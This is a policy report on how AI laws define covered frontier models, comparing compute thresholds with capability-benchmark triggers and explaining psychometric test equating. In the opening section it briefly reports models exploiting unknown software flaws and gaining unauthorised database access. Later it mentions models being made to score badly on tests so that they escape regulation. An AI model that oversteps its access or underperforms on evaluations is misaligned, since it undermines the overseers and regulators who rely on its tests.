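# Defining which AI models a rule covers by equating capability benchmark scores

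## Why would a rule cover an AI model for performing as well as another?

Laws on artificial intelligence tend to reserve their heaviest duties for a small group of the most capable general-purpose models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and a general-purpose model can write software or answer questions about chemistry although nobody built it for either job in particular. Lawmakers and companies often call the most capable ones frontier models. The condition that determines which models belong to the group is the law's trigger, and a model that meets the trigger is a covered model.

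Most triggers now in force are based on the computing power used to train a model. A few laws and bills instead cover a model if it performs about as well as some other model, whatever it took to build. These triggers depend on scores from tests that keep changing.

One reason to treat frontier models separately is that developers cannot readily predict a model's abilities before they build it and may not know all of them straight afterwards, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that people also use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so more is at stake when it fails. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

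The other reason to limit which models a rule covers is the cost of compliance. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the duties of transparency, safety planning and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted. A large company can afford to meet these duties, but a university group that trains a small model for research mostly cannot, and the public would gain little if it tried. Other fields handle this problem with a numerical threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American banks, which face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve once their assets reach $250 billion.

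### Why most laws count computing power

For AI, the usual number is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations used to train a model, expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 10,000 of the chips for a full year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three American states. The European Union set its threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP.

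The argument for using the number of operations in a model's training to estimate its danger has three steps. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as this number, called training compute, rises, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models with fewer prediction errors tend to perform better on real tasks, and models that perform better can do harm in more ways. Each step is only approximate, and Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

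They still defend using training compute because it is practical. A developer can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It can do so before training starts, since it has to reserve the chips and find the money first, and the EU's legislators relied on this when they required early notice from developers. Which duties make sense depends on this timing, which Bommasani and colleagues call "determination time". For example, a duty to guard a model against theft during training is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that the law covered the model. Compute also tracks developers' wealth. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, which kept most small firms and universities well below that threshold. If a developer's methods stay the same, it also cannot cut compute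 to escape the law without getting a worse model.

Computing use can be counted, but regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of verifying them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Cloud companies could in principle confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model, but so far this advantage is only theoretical.

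### Why a compute line ages

The deeper trouble is that 10^26 stays put while the performance a developer can buy with it does not.

As model designs and training procedures improve, developers can reach last year's performance with less compute. A compute threshold that once covered models of a given ability then stops covering some new models with the same ability.

Distillation speeds this up. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers produced by a large "teacher" model. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, because the most compute-intensive learning already happened when the teacher was trained. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat this as a way around the law, because the student can fall below the compute threshold even where an equally able model trained from scratch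 would have crossed it.

A threshold on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. Many recent models perform better because they reason at length before they reply, or produce several attempts and choose among them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute to answer. The hundredfold difference is illustrative and will vary by task. Ansari also looked at the European, American and British approaches and found that none attaches any duty to the compute used in answering.

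All of these changes make a compute line miss models, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets bring more models over it. When the Biden administration first adopted the 10^26 line in 2023, no model on the market had reached it, according to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that 239 models will be above the line by 2030. Lawmakers meant the line to cover a handful of models, and many of those 239 will be far less advanced than the best models of their day.

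Regulators can update the threshold, but Heim and Koessler describe reasons to move it in both directions. As methods improve, the regulator should lower it to keep covering the same level of ability. But a lower threshold covers more and more small developers, which is a reason to raise it. Repeated updates can also fail to keep a rule effective, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The controls defined supercomputers by their theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being meaningful, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a period of several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best".

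Few specialists conclude that governments should stop using compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve as a first filter, followed by closer examination of the models above it, and Bommasani and colleagues also advise against relying on compute alone. This two-step approach is sensible for models that the threshold catches needlessly, because the closer examination can exempt them. But it misses small, capable models below the threshold, which are never examined.

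### Judging a model by its performance

The obvious remedy is to base coverage on what a model can do. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". In 2026, Sexton and Maldonado both called for definitions based on capability. Such definitions offer a kind of fairness, because two developers whose models do the same things would have the same duties, even if one had spent a hundred times more than the other.

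A performance trigger has three parts. The *reference model* is the model or class of models whose performance sets the legal level. The *instrument* is the test or set of tests officials use to compare models. The *tolerance* is how close the results must be to count as "comparable", since two models almost never score exactly the same.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it is at most twelve months behind the best systems of the day on a wide range of general tests. The best systems of the day are the reference, the tests are the instrument, and the twelve months are the tolerance. The paper also quotes a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. In this second definition, the twelve months are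 part of the reference and there is no tolerance.

A tolerance in months allows a wider gap in scores when progress is fast than when it is slow. If the best score on a test rises by thirty points in a year, a one-year tolerance lets a model trail the leader by up to thirty points and still count as frontier. If the best score rises by only two points the next year, the allowed gap shrinks to two. Brundage and colleagues accept that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. A tolerance in points keeps the allowed gap fixed, but five points on an easy test and five points on a hard one can represent very different gaps in ability.

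The choice of reference matters even more. A *fixed reference* sets the required performance level using models from a stated date. Suppose a country's law covers every model that performs at least as well as Alder, a hypothetical model that was the best on sale on 1 January 2027. That level never rises, so if a model that runs on a laptop matches Alder in 2030, the law covers it, along with perhaps hundreds of others.

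A *moving reference* ties the level to the most advanced models at the time of judgement. Suppose a neighbouring country covers every model within five points of the top-scoring model on the day its regulator runs the tests. The laptop model of 2030 probably won't be covered there, because the leading models will score higher by then. Alder, covered in 2027, will no longer be covered either, although nobody has altered it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes the frontier under a capability-based definition as a "moving capability boundary", and Heim and Koessler read the EU's statutory wording as a moving reference.

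The better choice depends on what worries lawmakers. If they fear a particular ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, a fixed reference fits better, because the ability is no less dangerous once it becomes common. If they fear unfamiliar models, a moving reference fits better, because the rule can stop covering older models as regulators learn about them. The number of covered models keeps growing under a fixed reference, while a moving reference keeps it small by dropping models whose abilities may still be harmful.

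### What the scores rest on

Developers and researchers usually measure a model's capability with a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks called items. A benchmark might contain a few hundred items or many thousands, and the score is often the percentage a model gets right.

Benchmarks can become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If the best model scores 98% and a clearly weaker one scores 95%, a rule with a five-point tolerance treats them as equals. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's items or answers appear in a model's training data, so the model's score partly reflects memory.

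Even a fresh benchmark is a less reliable measure than a count of operations. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in how a tester words a question can produce large differences in the answers. Researchers also disagree on which tests to use, and in 2024 they had at least three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. A developer might also deliberately make a model score badly. No score exists until there is a model to test, so a performance trigger alone cannot impose duties on the early stages of training.

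Experts disagree about whether outsiders can verify performance more easily than compute. Heim and Koessler think performance will be harder to verify. Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders may be able to rerun a test, whereas checking compute may mean monitoring the developer's hardware. The answer depends largely on who has access to the model. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a model that is already on sale. For an unreleased model, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation, and compute is probably easier to confirm at that stage.

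### Two ways to be wrong

Any trigger can cover a model it should not (a false positive) or miss one it should cover (a false negative). A false positive makes a developer pay for audits and reports that protect nobody, which the Center for Data Innovation calls "a compliance tax". A false negative lets a model with serious abilities reach the public without the scrutiny lawmakers intended.

A lower threshold misses fewer models but burdens more developers needlessly, and a higher one does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs a better measurement. A performance trigger could provide one because it removes one source of mismatch between what the law measures and what it is meant to address, though others remain. Brundage and colleagues warn that a specialised system, such as one trained on particular kinds of data, may be dangerous in its own field and still score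 poorly on general benchmarks. A rule based on general performance will miss such a system however well the tests work.

Lawmakers may also pick the wrong performance level, and no testing method can correct that. The more technical danger is that the level shifts when the regulator changes tests. Suppose Alder scored 62 on the benchmark its country's regulator used in 2027. Two years later the items have leaked, and the regulator brings in a new benchmark. It must now find the new score that represents the same performance as 62 on the old test. Say the right answer is 51. If the regulator settles on 48, the rule covers models that perform worse than Alder did. If it settles on 54, the rule misses some models as good as Alder. Either mistake changes who must obey the law without a vote by the legislature. The regulator can run Alder on the new test if the developer still has a working copy,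 but one model's result is too little to base a legal threshold on. Can a regulator change tests while keeping the threshold at the same level of performance?

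## Which laws and proposals have used comparable performance?

A regulator can keep a threshold steady only if the law defines the level of performance it represents. A few laws, bills and industry definitions have tried to define that level by comparing one model's performance with another's. None of them explains how to find the equivalent level on new tests, and most don't name the tests. The most instructive example is a California bill that never became law. Within four months, its sponsor rewrote the comparison and then removed it from the text.

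### California's "similar performance" clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. The first version covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if it could reasonably be expected to show "similar performance" to such a model on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. Industry practice and standards bodies would determine what counted as similar performance. The bill also covered a model that fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

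The one-benchmark route seems meant to keep models from escaping coverage because of a single weak spot. A model that matched the leaders at writing software and answering chemistry questions, but did badly on one mathematics test, would have stayed covered. However, the bill set no threshold on any benchmark, so it is unclear what "the relevant threshold" meant.

The words "in 2024" were also a problem, because their position seemed to limit the compute route to models trained that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024), prepared for an April hearing, said that the words had been left in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. By 16 April, they had instead been moved to the performance route. The bill, by then called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set no date for the compute route. Its performance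 route covered a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The Senate passed this wording in May.

In its new position, the date fixes the standard of comparison. Developers get more capability out of 10^26 operations every year, so a comparison with "a model trained with 10^26 operations" and no year would have meant a higher standard in 2028 than in 2024. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the date as the bill's way of allowing for this progress.

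The performance clause made the bill cover more models than a compute threshold alone would have, because a model had to meet only one of the conditions. The April wording was broader than the February wording in one respect and narrower in two others. It added "or greater", which closed a gap, since a literal reader could have argued that a much better model was not "similar". But it removed the one-benchmark route and required the developer's expectation to rest on the quantity of compute. It is therefore unclear whether the clause covered distilled models, which perform better than their own compute would suggest.

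The reference was also untestable in 2024, because the first model to use 10^26 operations, Grok 3, came out only in February 2025. A developer applying the clause in 2024 would have had to estimate how a model that did not exist would score on benchmarks the bill did not name, then predict whether its own untrained model would do about as well. Grok 3 could later have served as a stand-in, with some argument over whether a model released in February 2025 counts as a 2024 model.

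The February version also let a developer declare a covered model safe before training it if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an uncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The developer could instead compare it with a covered model that had already qualified as safe. In both cases, the developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. The April version added that the new model must not have greater general capability than the model it was compared with.

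### From "or" to "and"

The Legislature's amendment of 5 June 2024 replaced the performance clause with a cost threshold. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices as the developer reasonably assessed them. The same amendment removed the benchmarks from the exemption, leaving only the phrase "equal or lesser general capability". Soon afterwards, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption.

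MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, written the week of the June amendment, attributes the change to industry groups' concern that the clause would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability, even ones that did worse on any given benchmark. The point about benchmark scores better fits the one-benchmark route, which had already been removed by mid-April. The main concern was sound, though, because any fixed reference covers more small models over time.

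In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the amendment under the heading "The Big Flip". Two hypothetical models illustrate its effect. Birch, a 2027 model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, performs as well as the 2024 reference. Cedar, a 2029 model, is trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which by then cost only $40 million. The May wording covers Birch for its performance and Cedar for its compute, but the June wording covers neither.

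How soon the cost floor would have mattered depends on which estimate of compute prices is right. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* assumes that 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at the time, so the floor made no difference at first. Heim and Koessler estimated a cost of about $70 million for 2024. At that price, the floor would have exempted models trained with less than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations from the start.

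The final text, enrolled on 3 September 2024, required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds every year, beginning by January 2027. Only a new statute could change the cost floor, apart from adjustments for inflation, and this greatly weakened the agency's updating power. Suppose that $100 million buys 5 × 10^26 operations in 2029, and the agency lowers the main compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because small models have become dangerous. The change has no effect, because a model still has to use about 5 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost floor. The agency could have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it, so it could not have brought Birch back under the rule.

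When Newsom vetoed the bill that month and questioned its reliance on cost and computation, nothing else was left in the definition.

### The European Union's moving reference

Some definitions describe a model's capabilities without comparing it to another model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described a class of models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts acquire biological weapons. An official applying that description would have had to judge the danger directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order used a simple compute count for its reporting duties until the Commerce Department could write more detailed criteria.

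The EU's AI Act compares models to decide which general-purpose models count as models "with systemic risk" and face extra duties. Models fall into that class mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general ...". This threshold moves as the leading models change. On its face it has no tolerance, so a strict reader would include only models level with the leaders. The plural "models" leaves some room, however, because the Act does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. Counting the top three would put the threshold near the third-best model, while counting the top twenty would put it much lower.

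Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In practice, classification depends mostly on a presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, unless its provider can show otherwise.

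Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With that notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The definition and the presumption cover increasingly different models over time, because the most advanced models keep improving while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. A company that trains a middling model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 falls under the presumption even if its model is far behind the leading ones. The company would naturally argue that its model scores lower, and the Commission would then have to decide how much lower is enough, because the Act doesn't specify a margin. A model trained with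 fewer than 10^25 operations can also meet the definition by matching the leading models, but this is harder to notice because someone has to test the model first.

When the Commission designates a model itself, it considers seven criteria in Annex XIII, one of which is benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The Commission doesn't have to equate scores exactly, because it can rely on the other criteria when tests are inconclusive. This flexibility makes its decisions harder for providers to predict.

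The Commission can also amend the compute threshold and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology changes. It can therefore add new tests without new legislation, which California's agency could not have done. The Act does not require a new benchmark to preserve the level of the old one, but researchers have proposed a capability score for the EU that might help.

### A lighter regime for models that score no higher

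The Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code contains a more exact comparison, which affects how much work the provider of a covered model must do, not whether the model is covered. This is the closest that European practice comes to attaching a legal consequence to two models' scores.

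A provider first picks a "safe reference model", one whose risks it has good grounds to consider acceptable and whose workings it knows well. One of its own earlier models often qualifies. The provider may then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The provider also must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur, or know of any difference between the models, such as in their design or safeguards, that would increase the risk. A provider that meets these conditions can skip some of the more demanding steps, including independent external evaluation.

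This is much the same idea as the exemption in California's February 2024 draft, with a margin of error added. The margin matters because a rule that requires a lower score on every benchmark is hard to pass. Suppose two models are equally able, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of five unrelated benchmarks. The new model then has only about a 3% chance of scoring lower on all five, so without the margin it would nearly always fail. That error is on the side of caution, since the provider of a model that fails just does the full evaluation.

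The Code's comparison also avoids the problem of changing tests. The provider can run both models on the same benchmarks at the same time, so it never has to convert scores from an old test to a new one. This works as long as the reference model still runs and the provider has access to it. A company can usually keep its own previous model available, but a regulator that had to compare every company's models with one fixed reference for ten years would find it harder.

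### Definitions outside the law

The two definitions from outside government that use a twelve-month window usually give the same answer, although they sound like opposites. The Frontier Model Forum asks whether a model beats the older models in wide use, while Brundage and colleagues ask whether it is no more than a year behind the newest ones. Suppose the best model of December 2025 went into wide use immediately and scores 70 on a suitable set of tests, and the best model of December 2026 scores 85. A new model would then need to score above 70 under the Forum's definition, and at least 70 under Brundage and colleagues' definition, to match the leader of a year ago.

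The auditing line and the Forum's line differ when the leading model of a year ago was not widely available. If a company had a model that would have scored 78 in December 2025 but shared it with only a few customers, that model could raise the auditing line to 78, while the Forum's line would stay at 70. The Forum also accepts either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a model might qualify because it is skilled at something dangerous, even if it is unremarkable otherwise. A vague boundary does less harm in the Forum's definition than in a statute, because the Forum uses it to decide which companies can join, a much lighter consequence than a legal duty.

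An American export rule also used a moving reference, but a different one. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on exporting the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. The reasoning was that there is little point in guarding a model when foreign buyers can download a better one. A controlled model could therefore become exempt as soon as a competitor released a more powerful open-weight model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

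| Text | Reference | Instrument | Tolerance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Model trained with over 10^26 operations; date unclear | Commonly used benchmarks, unnamed | "Similar" | Industry practice and standards bodies |
| SB 1047, April and May 2024 | Model trained with over 10^26 operations in 2024 (fixed) | Commonly used benchmarks of general performance, unnamed | "Similar or greater" | Developer at first; no other body named |
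| EU AI Act | Most advanced general-purpose models (moving) | Technical tools including benchmarks; presumption at 10^25 operations | "Match or exceed" | Provider notifies, Commission decides |
| EU Code of Practice | Safe reference model that the provider picks | Benchmarks relevant to the risk | Negligible margin of error | Provider, under the Commission's supervision |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Best open-weight model (moving) | Compute above 10^26, then relative power | None stated | Exporter at first, then Commerce Department |
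| Frontier Model Forum | Models in wide use for at least twelve months (moving) | Performance benchmarks or high-risk assessments | None | The Forum, for membership |
| Brundage and colleagues | Best systems of the day (moving) | Wide range of general tests | Twelve months | No official body |

How much a rule relies on translating scores between benchmarks depends mostly on the reference it compares models against. With a twelve-month window, a tester can run this year's models and last year's on the same current benchmarks, so nobody needs to know what a 2024 score would mean today. SB 1047's performance clause used a fixed 2024 level, which would have had to be translated to new benchmarks for as long as the law was in force. The bill gave no method for doing this.

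### The position in December 2026

The three state laws in the AEI survey all use compute. New York's RAISE Act once had a clause on distilled models, but lawmakers removed it when they amended the act. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, counts compute from the original training run and any later training by the developer, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

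An earlier draft of SB 53 covered some models below the compute threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lawmakers excluded those models in response to the bill's opponents. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. This was the second year in a row that California's legislators dropped smaller models from a frontier bill to satisfy its critics. They knew that this could leave out dangerous models, since the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

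In place of the Attorney General's power, the law requires an annual review in which the California Department of Technology recommends whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's register of agency reports showed no filing as of August 2026. Any change the department recommends would still need a vote in the Legislature.

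The trigger is fixed, but in its review the department must consider whether the definition of a frontier model still covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and that frontier moves as models improve. The department has no set test for judging this and no set margin for how far behind the frontier a model can be. It could use the phrase to justify either a higher compute threshold or a performance test.

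The other criteria for the review mostly favour compute. The department has to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model, and that outsiders can verify. Developers know a model's compute before they know its performance, and compute is simpler to measure, so a performance test could be better only on verification, mainly for models already on sale. The department must also follow a federal definition if Congress or a federal agency adopts one that suits the law's purposes.

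*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement by the Governor of California on 18 November, proposes extending the state's rules well beyond transparency, with baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. It includes no new criterion for which models are covered. Standards that apply to every AI company may not need one, but California would still have to decide which models are powerful enough for the stricter oversight.

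## What must be true before two tests can be equated?

None of the laws and bills that compare models explains how to translate a level of performance on one test into a score on another. Educational testers have worked on that problem for about a century. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces their work to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the American military used to select recruits in the First World War. To prevent cheating, its designers made several versions by randomly assigning questions to each, then kept the versions that proved about equally difficult.

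Large exams need several versions, which testers call forms, because people who sit an exam late could otherwise learn the questions from those who sat it early. No two forms are exactly equal in difficulty, so testers adjust the scores. Linking is the general name for any method that relates scores on one test to scores on another. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares linking to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but warns that 35°C is always 95°F, whereas a link between two tests is an estimate from particular test takers' results and always contains some error.

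### Aligning scores and predicting them

Suppose a regulator has set a cut score of 75 on an old benchmark, so the rule covers any model that scores 75 or more. To find the equivalent score on a new benchmark, the regulator runs the same group of models on both. The models average 60 on the old benchmark, with a standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the average) of 10. They average 40 on the new benchmark, with a standard deviation of 15.

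One approach is to align the two scales. Linear linking treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from the group's average:

new score = new average + (new SD ÷ old SD) × (old score − old average)

A score of 75 on the old test is 15 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, above that test's average. The equivalent score on the new test is 40 + 1.5 × 15 = 62.5. Reversing the formula turns 62.5 back into 75.

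Linear linking works well if the two sets of scores have a similar shape. If the new test leaves most models bunched near the bottom and a few far ahead, equipercentile linking fits better. It matches ranks:

new score = G⁻¹(F(old score))

Here F gives the share of the group at or below a score on the old test, G does the same for the new test, and G⁻¹ converts a share back into a score on the new test. If 93% of the models score 75 or less on the old test, the new cut is the score that 93% of them score at or below on the new test. This method can follow a curved relationship between the tests, but it needs more data, and testers usually smooth out chance bumps in the scores.

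The regulator might instead ask what a model that scored exactly 75 on the old test will probably score on the new one. That is a prediction, and the standard tool is regression, which adds the correlation between the two tests to the linear formula:

predicted new score = new average + correlation × (new SD ÷ old SD) × (old score − old average)

With a correlation of 0.8, the predicted score is 40 + 0.8 × 1.5 × 15 = 58, which is a better forecast for a single model than 62.5. It is lower because a very high score is partly due to luck or to strengths specific to that test, and neither fully carries over to another test.

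Regression is unsuitable for setting a legal threshold, because converting a score to the new test and back does not return the original score. A score of 58 is 1.2 standard deviations above the new test's average, and regressing it back to the old test gives 60 + 0.8 × 1.2 × 10 = 69.6, not 75. A regulator that moved to the new test and later returned to the old one would have lowered its threshold by more than five points without deciding to. Each further change of test would move the threshold closer to the average. After five changes, each with a correlation of 0.8, a threshold that began 1.5 standard deviations above the average would be only about half a standard deviation above it. The first change alone would also make the rule cover more models. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of models exceed 75 on the old test and about 12% exceed 58 on the new one.

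Alignment avoids this slide, but it cannot make up for a weak correlation. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cut of 62.5 covers the same share of models as the old cut, but only about half of the models above 75 on the old test also score above 62.5 on the new one. Moses reports a rule of thumb from Neil Dorans, a specialist in linking, that testers should not publish an alignment of two different tests unless their correlation is at least 0.866. With that correlation, knowing a score on one test halves the uncertainty about the other, compared with a reduction of only 40% at 0.8. A regulator whose tests correlate too weakly needs a new test that more closely resembles the old one, because changing the formula will not help.

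### The requirements for equating

Equating uses the same formulas as alignment but supports a stronger claim, that it makes no difference which of the two tests someone took. Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, treat equating as the strictest kind of linking. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) set out the five usual requirements: the same construct, equal reliability, symmetry, equity and population invariance.

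A construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure. If two tests measure different constructs, the formula still produces a number, but a misleading one. The SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, are a mild example. Moses describes a conversion table in which mathematics made up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total, and the right conversion differed for men and women. A benchmark of short programming puzzles and one of software projects lasting several days could differ in the same way. A model that excels at puzzles but does poorly on long projects would fall below the rule's threshold when the regulator changed tests, even though its abilities had not changed.

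Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers rather than chance. According to old testers' lore repeated by the National Research Council, when two forms of a test differ in reliability, a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable one, because it offers a better chance of an undeserved high score. An AI developer hoping to escape a rule would want an undeserved low score instead. If its model is slightly above the rule's threshold, the less reliable test gives it a better chance of scoring below.

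Symmetry means that converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score. Linear and equipercentile linking meet this requirement, but regression does not.

Equity means that test takers at every level of ability should be indifferent to which of the two tests they take. Equal averages don't guarantee this. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* gives an example in which two forms of a school test produce virtually the same average, and the same share of students pass each form if the cut score is 198, 199 or 201. At a cut score of 200, the shares differ by five percentage points. A legal trigger uses one cut score, so a link that is good on average can still fail at that score.

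Population invariance means that the conversion should be the same whichever group of test takers it is based on. Suppose the regulator repeats its calculation using only open-weight models, which average 55 on the old test and 30 on the new one, with the same standard deviations as before. A 75 on the old test now converts to 60 on the new one instead of 62.5. The open-weight models do relatively worse on the new test, so the two tests are probably not measuring quite the same thing.

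Moses adds a sixth requirement, equal conditions of measurement, which covers instructions, timing, permitted aids and whether people work on paper or on a computer. Small changes in these conditions can add up to a large change in scores. In 1984 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what American pupils know, changed several details of its reading test. Scores then fell sharply in 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds. According to the National Research Council, investigators found many very small effects, none of which could have caused the fall by itself. For an AI model, the conditions would include the wording of the prompt, the software tools it can use and how long it can reason before answering.

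### Lord's result

Nobody expects real tests to meet all of these requirements exactly. Frederic Lord, an American psychometrician, proved in 1980 that one of them, equity, almost never holds. His definition requires that, among people with the same true score (the average they would get over endless repetitions of a test), converted scores from one form have exactly the same distribution as scores on the other. The usual summary of Lord's proof is that equating is "either impossible or unnecessary" (Brennan, 2010, *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*). The proof shows that equity is possible only if both forms are perfectly reliable or are statistically the same test.

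Testers responded by adopting weaker requirements. First-order equity requires only that equally able people get the same score on average whichever form they take. Second-order equity also requires their scores to vary by the same amount on both forms. Brennan shows that linear linking achieves first-order equity if the two forms are equally reliable, and second-order equity if errors are also the same size at every level of ability. When the relationship between the forms is curved, neither holds exactly, but higher reliability usually brings both closer to holding.

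His formulas can be used to estimate the effect of unequal reliability. Suppose the regulator's old test has a reliability of 0.9 and its new one 0.8, with errors of constant size on each. Scores from the new test, once converted to the old scale, have twice the error variance of scores from the old test. They also drift towards the average. A model whose true score on the old test is exactly 75 would get a converted score of about 74.1 on average, so it would fall below the line more than half the time.

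In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, van der Linden (2019) found that Lord's proof relied on an incorrect statistical assumption, although the theorem itself is true. He also showed that the answer reverses if the problem is relaxed slightly, so that any two tests of the same ability can be equated, whatever their length or reliability. Van der Linden has long advocated local equating, which uses a different conversion at each level of ability. Moses objects that this probably breaks the requirements for consistent scoring and population invariance. The objection is stronger in law than in education, because two models with the same score on the same test could receive different converted scores, and a regulator would struggle to defend that to a developer whose model was covered as a result.

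### Who takes which test

The formulas need data that separate the difficulty of the tests from the ability of the test-takers. If this year's group scores lower than last year's, the test may be harder or the group may be weaker.

The simplest solution is to give both tests to the same people. Testers can then calculate the correlation between the scores and check whether the two tests seem to measure the same thing. The main drawback is that people get tired, or learn something from the first test that helps them on the second. Testers can avoid this by splitting a large group at random and giving each half a different test. Random halves should have nearly the same ability, so any difference in scores reflects the tests. However, this method needs many more people to reach the same precision, and testers can't calculate the correlation because nobody takes both tests.

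Many programmes can do neither, because the groups sit the exam in different years and differ in ability. These programmes include an anchor, a set of items that both groups answer. Suppose the 2027 models average 60 on the old test and 50% on the anchor, while the 2028 models average 60 on the new test and 70% on the anchor. The anchor shows that the 2028 models are more able. Since they still average only 60 on the new test, it must be harder than the old one. The regulator can then link the old test to the anchor using the 2027 models, link the anchor to the new test using the 2028 models, and apply the two conversions in turn.

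This works only if the anchor behaves like a smaller version of the full test. Moses gives the standard advice that the anchor should contain at least 20 items or 20% of the test's items and match the test in content and average difficulty.

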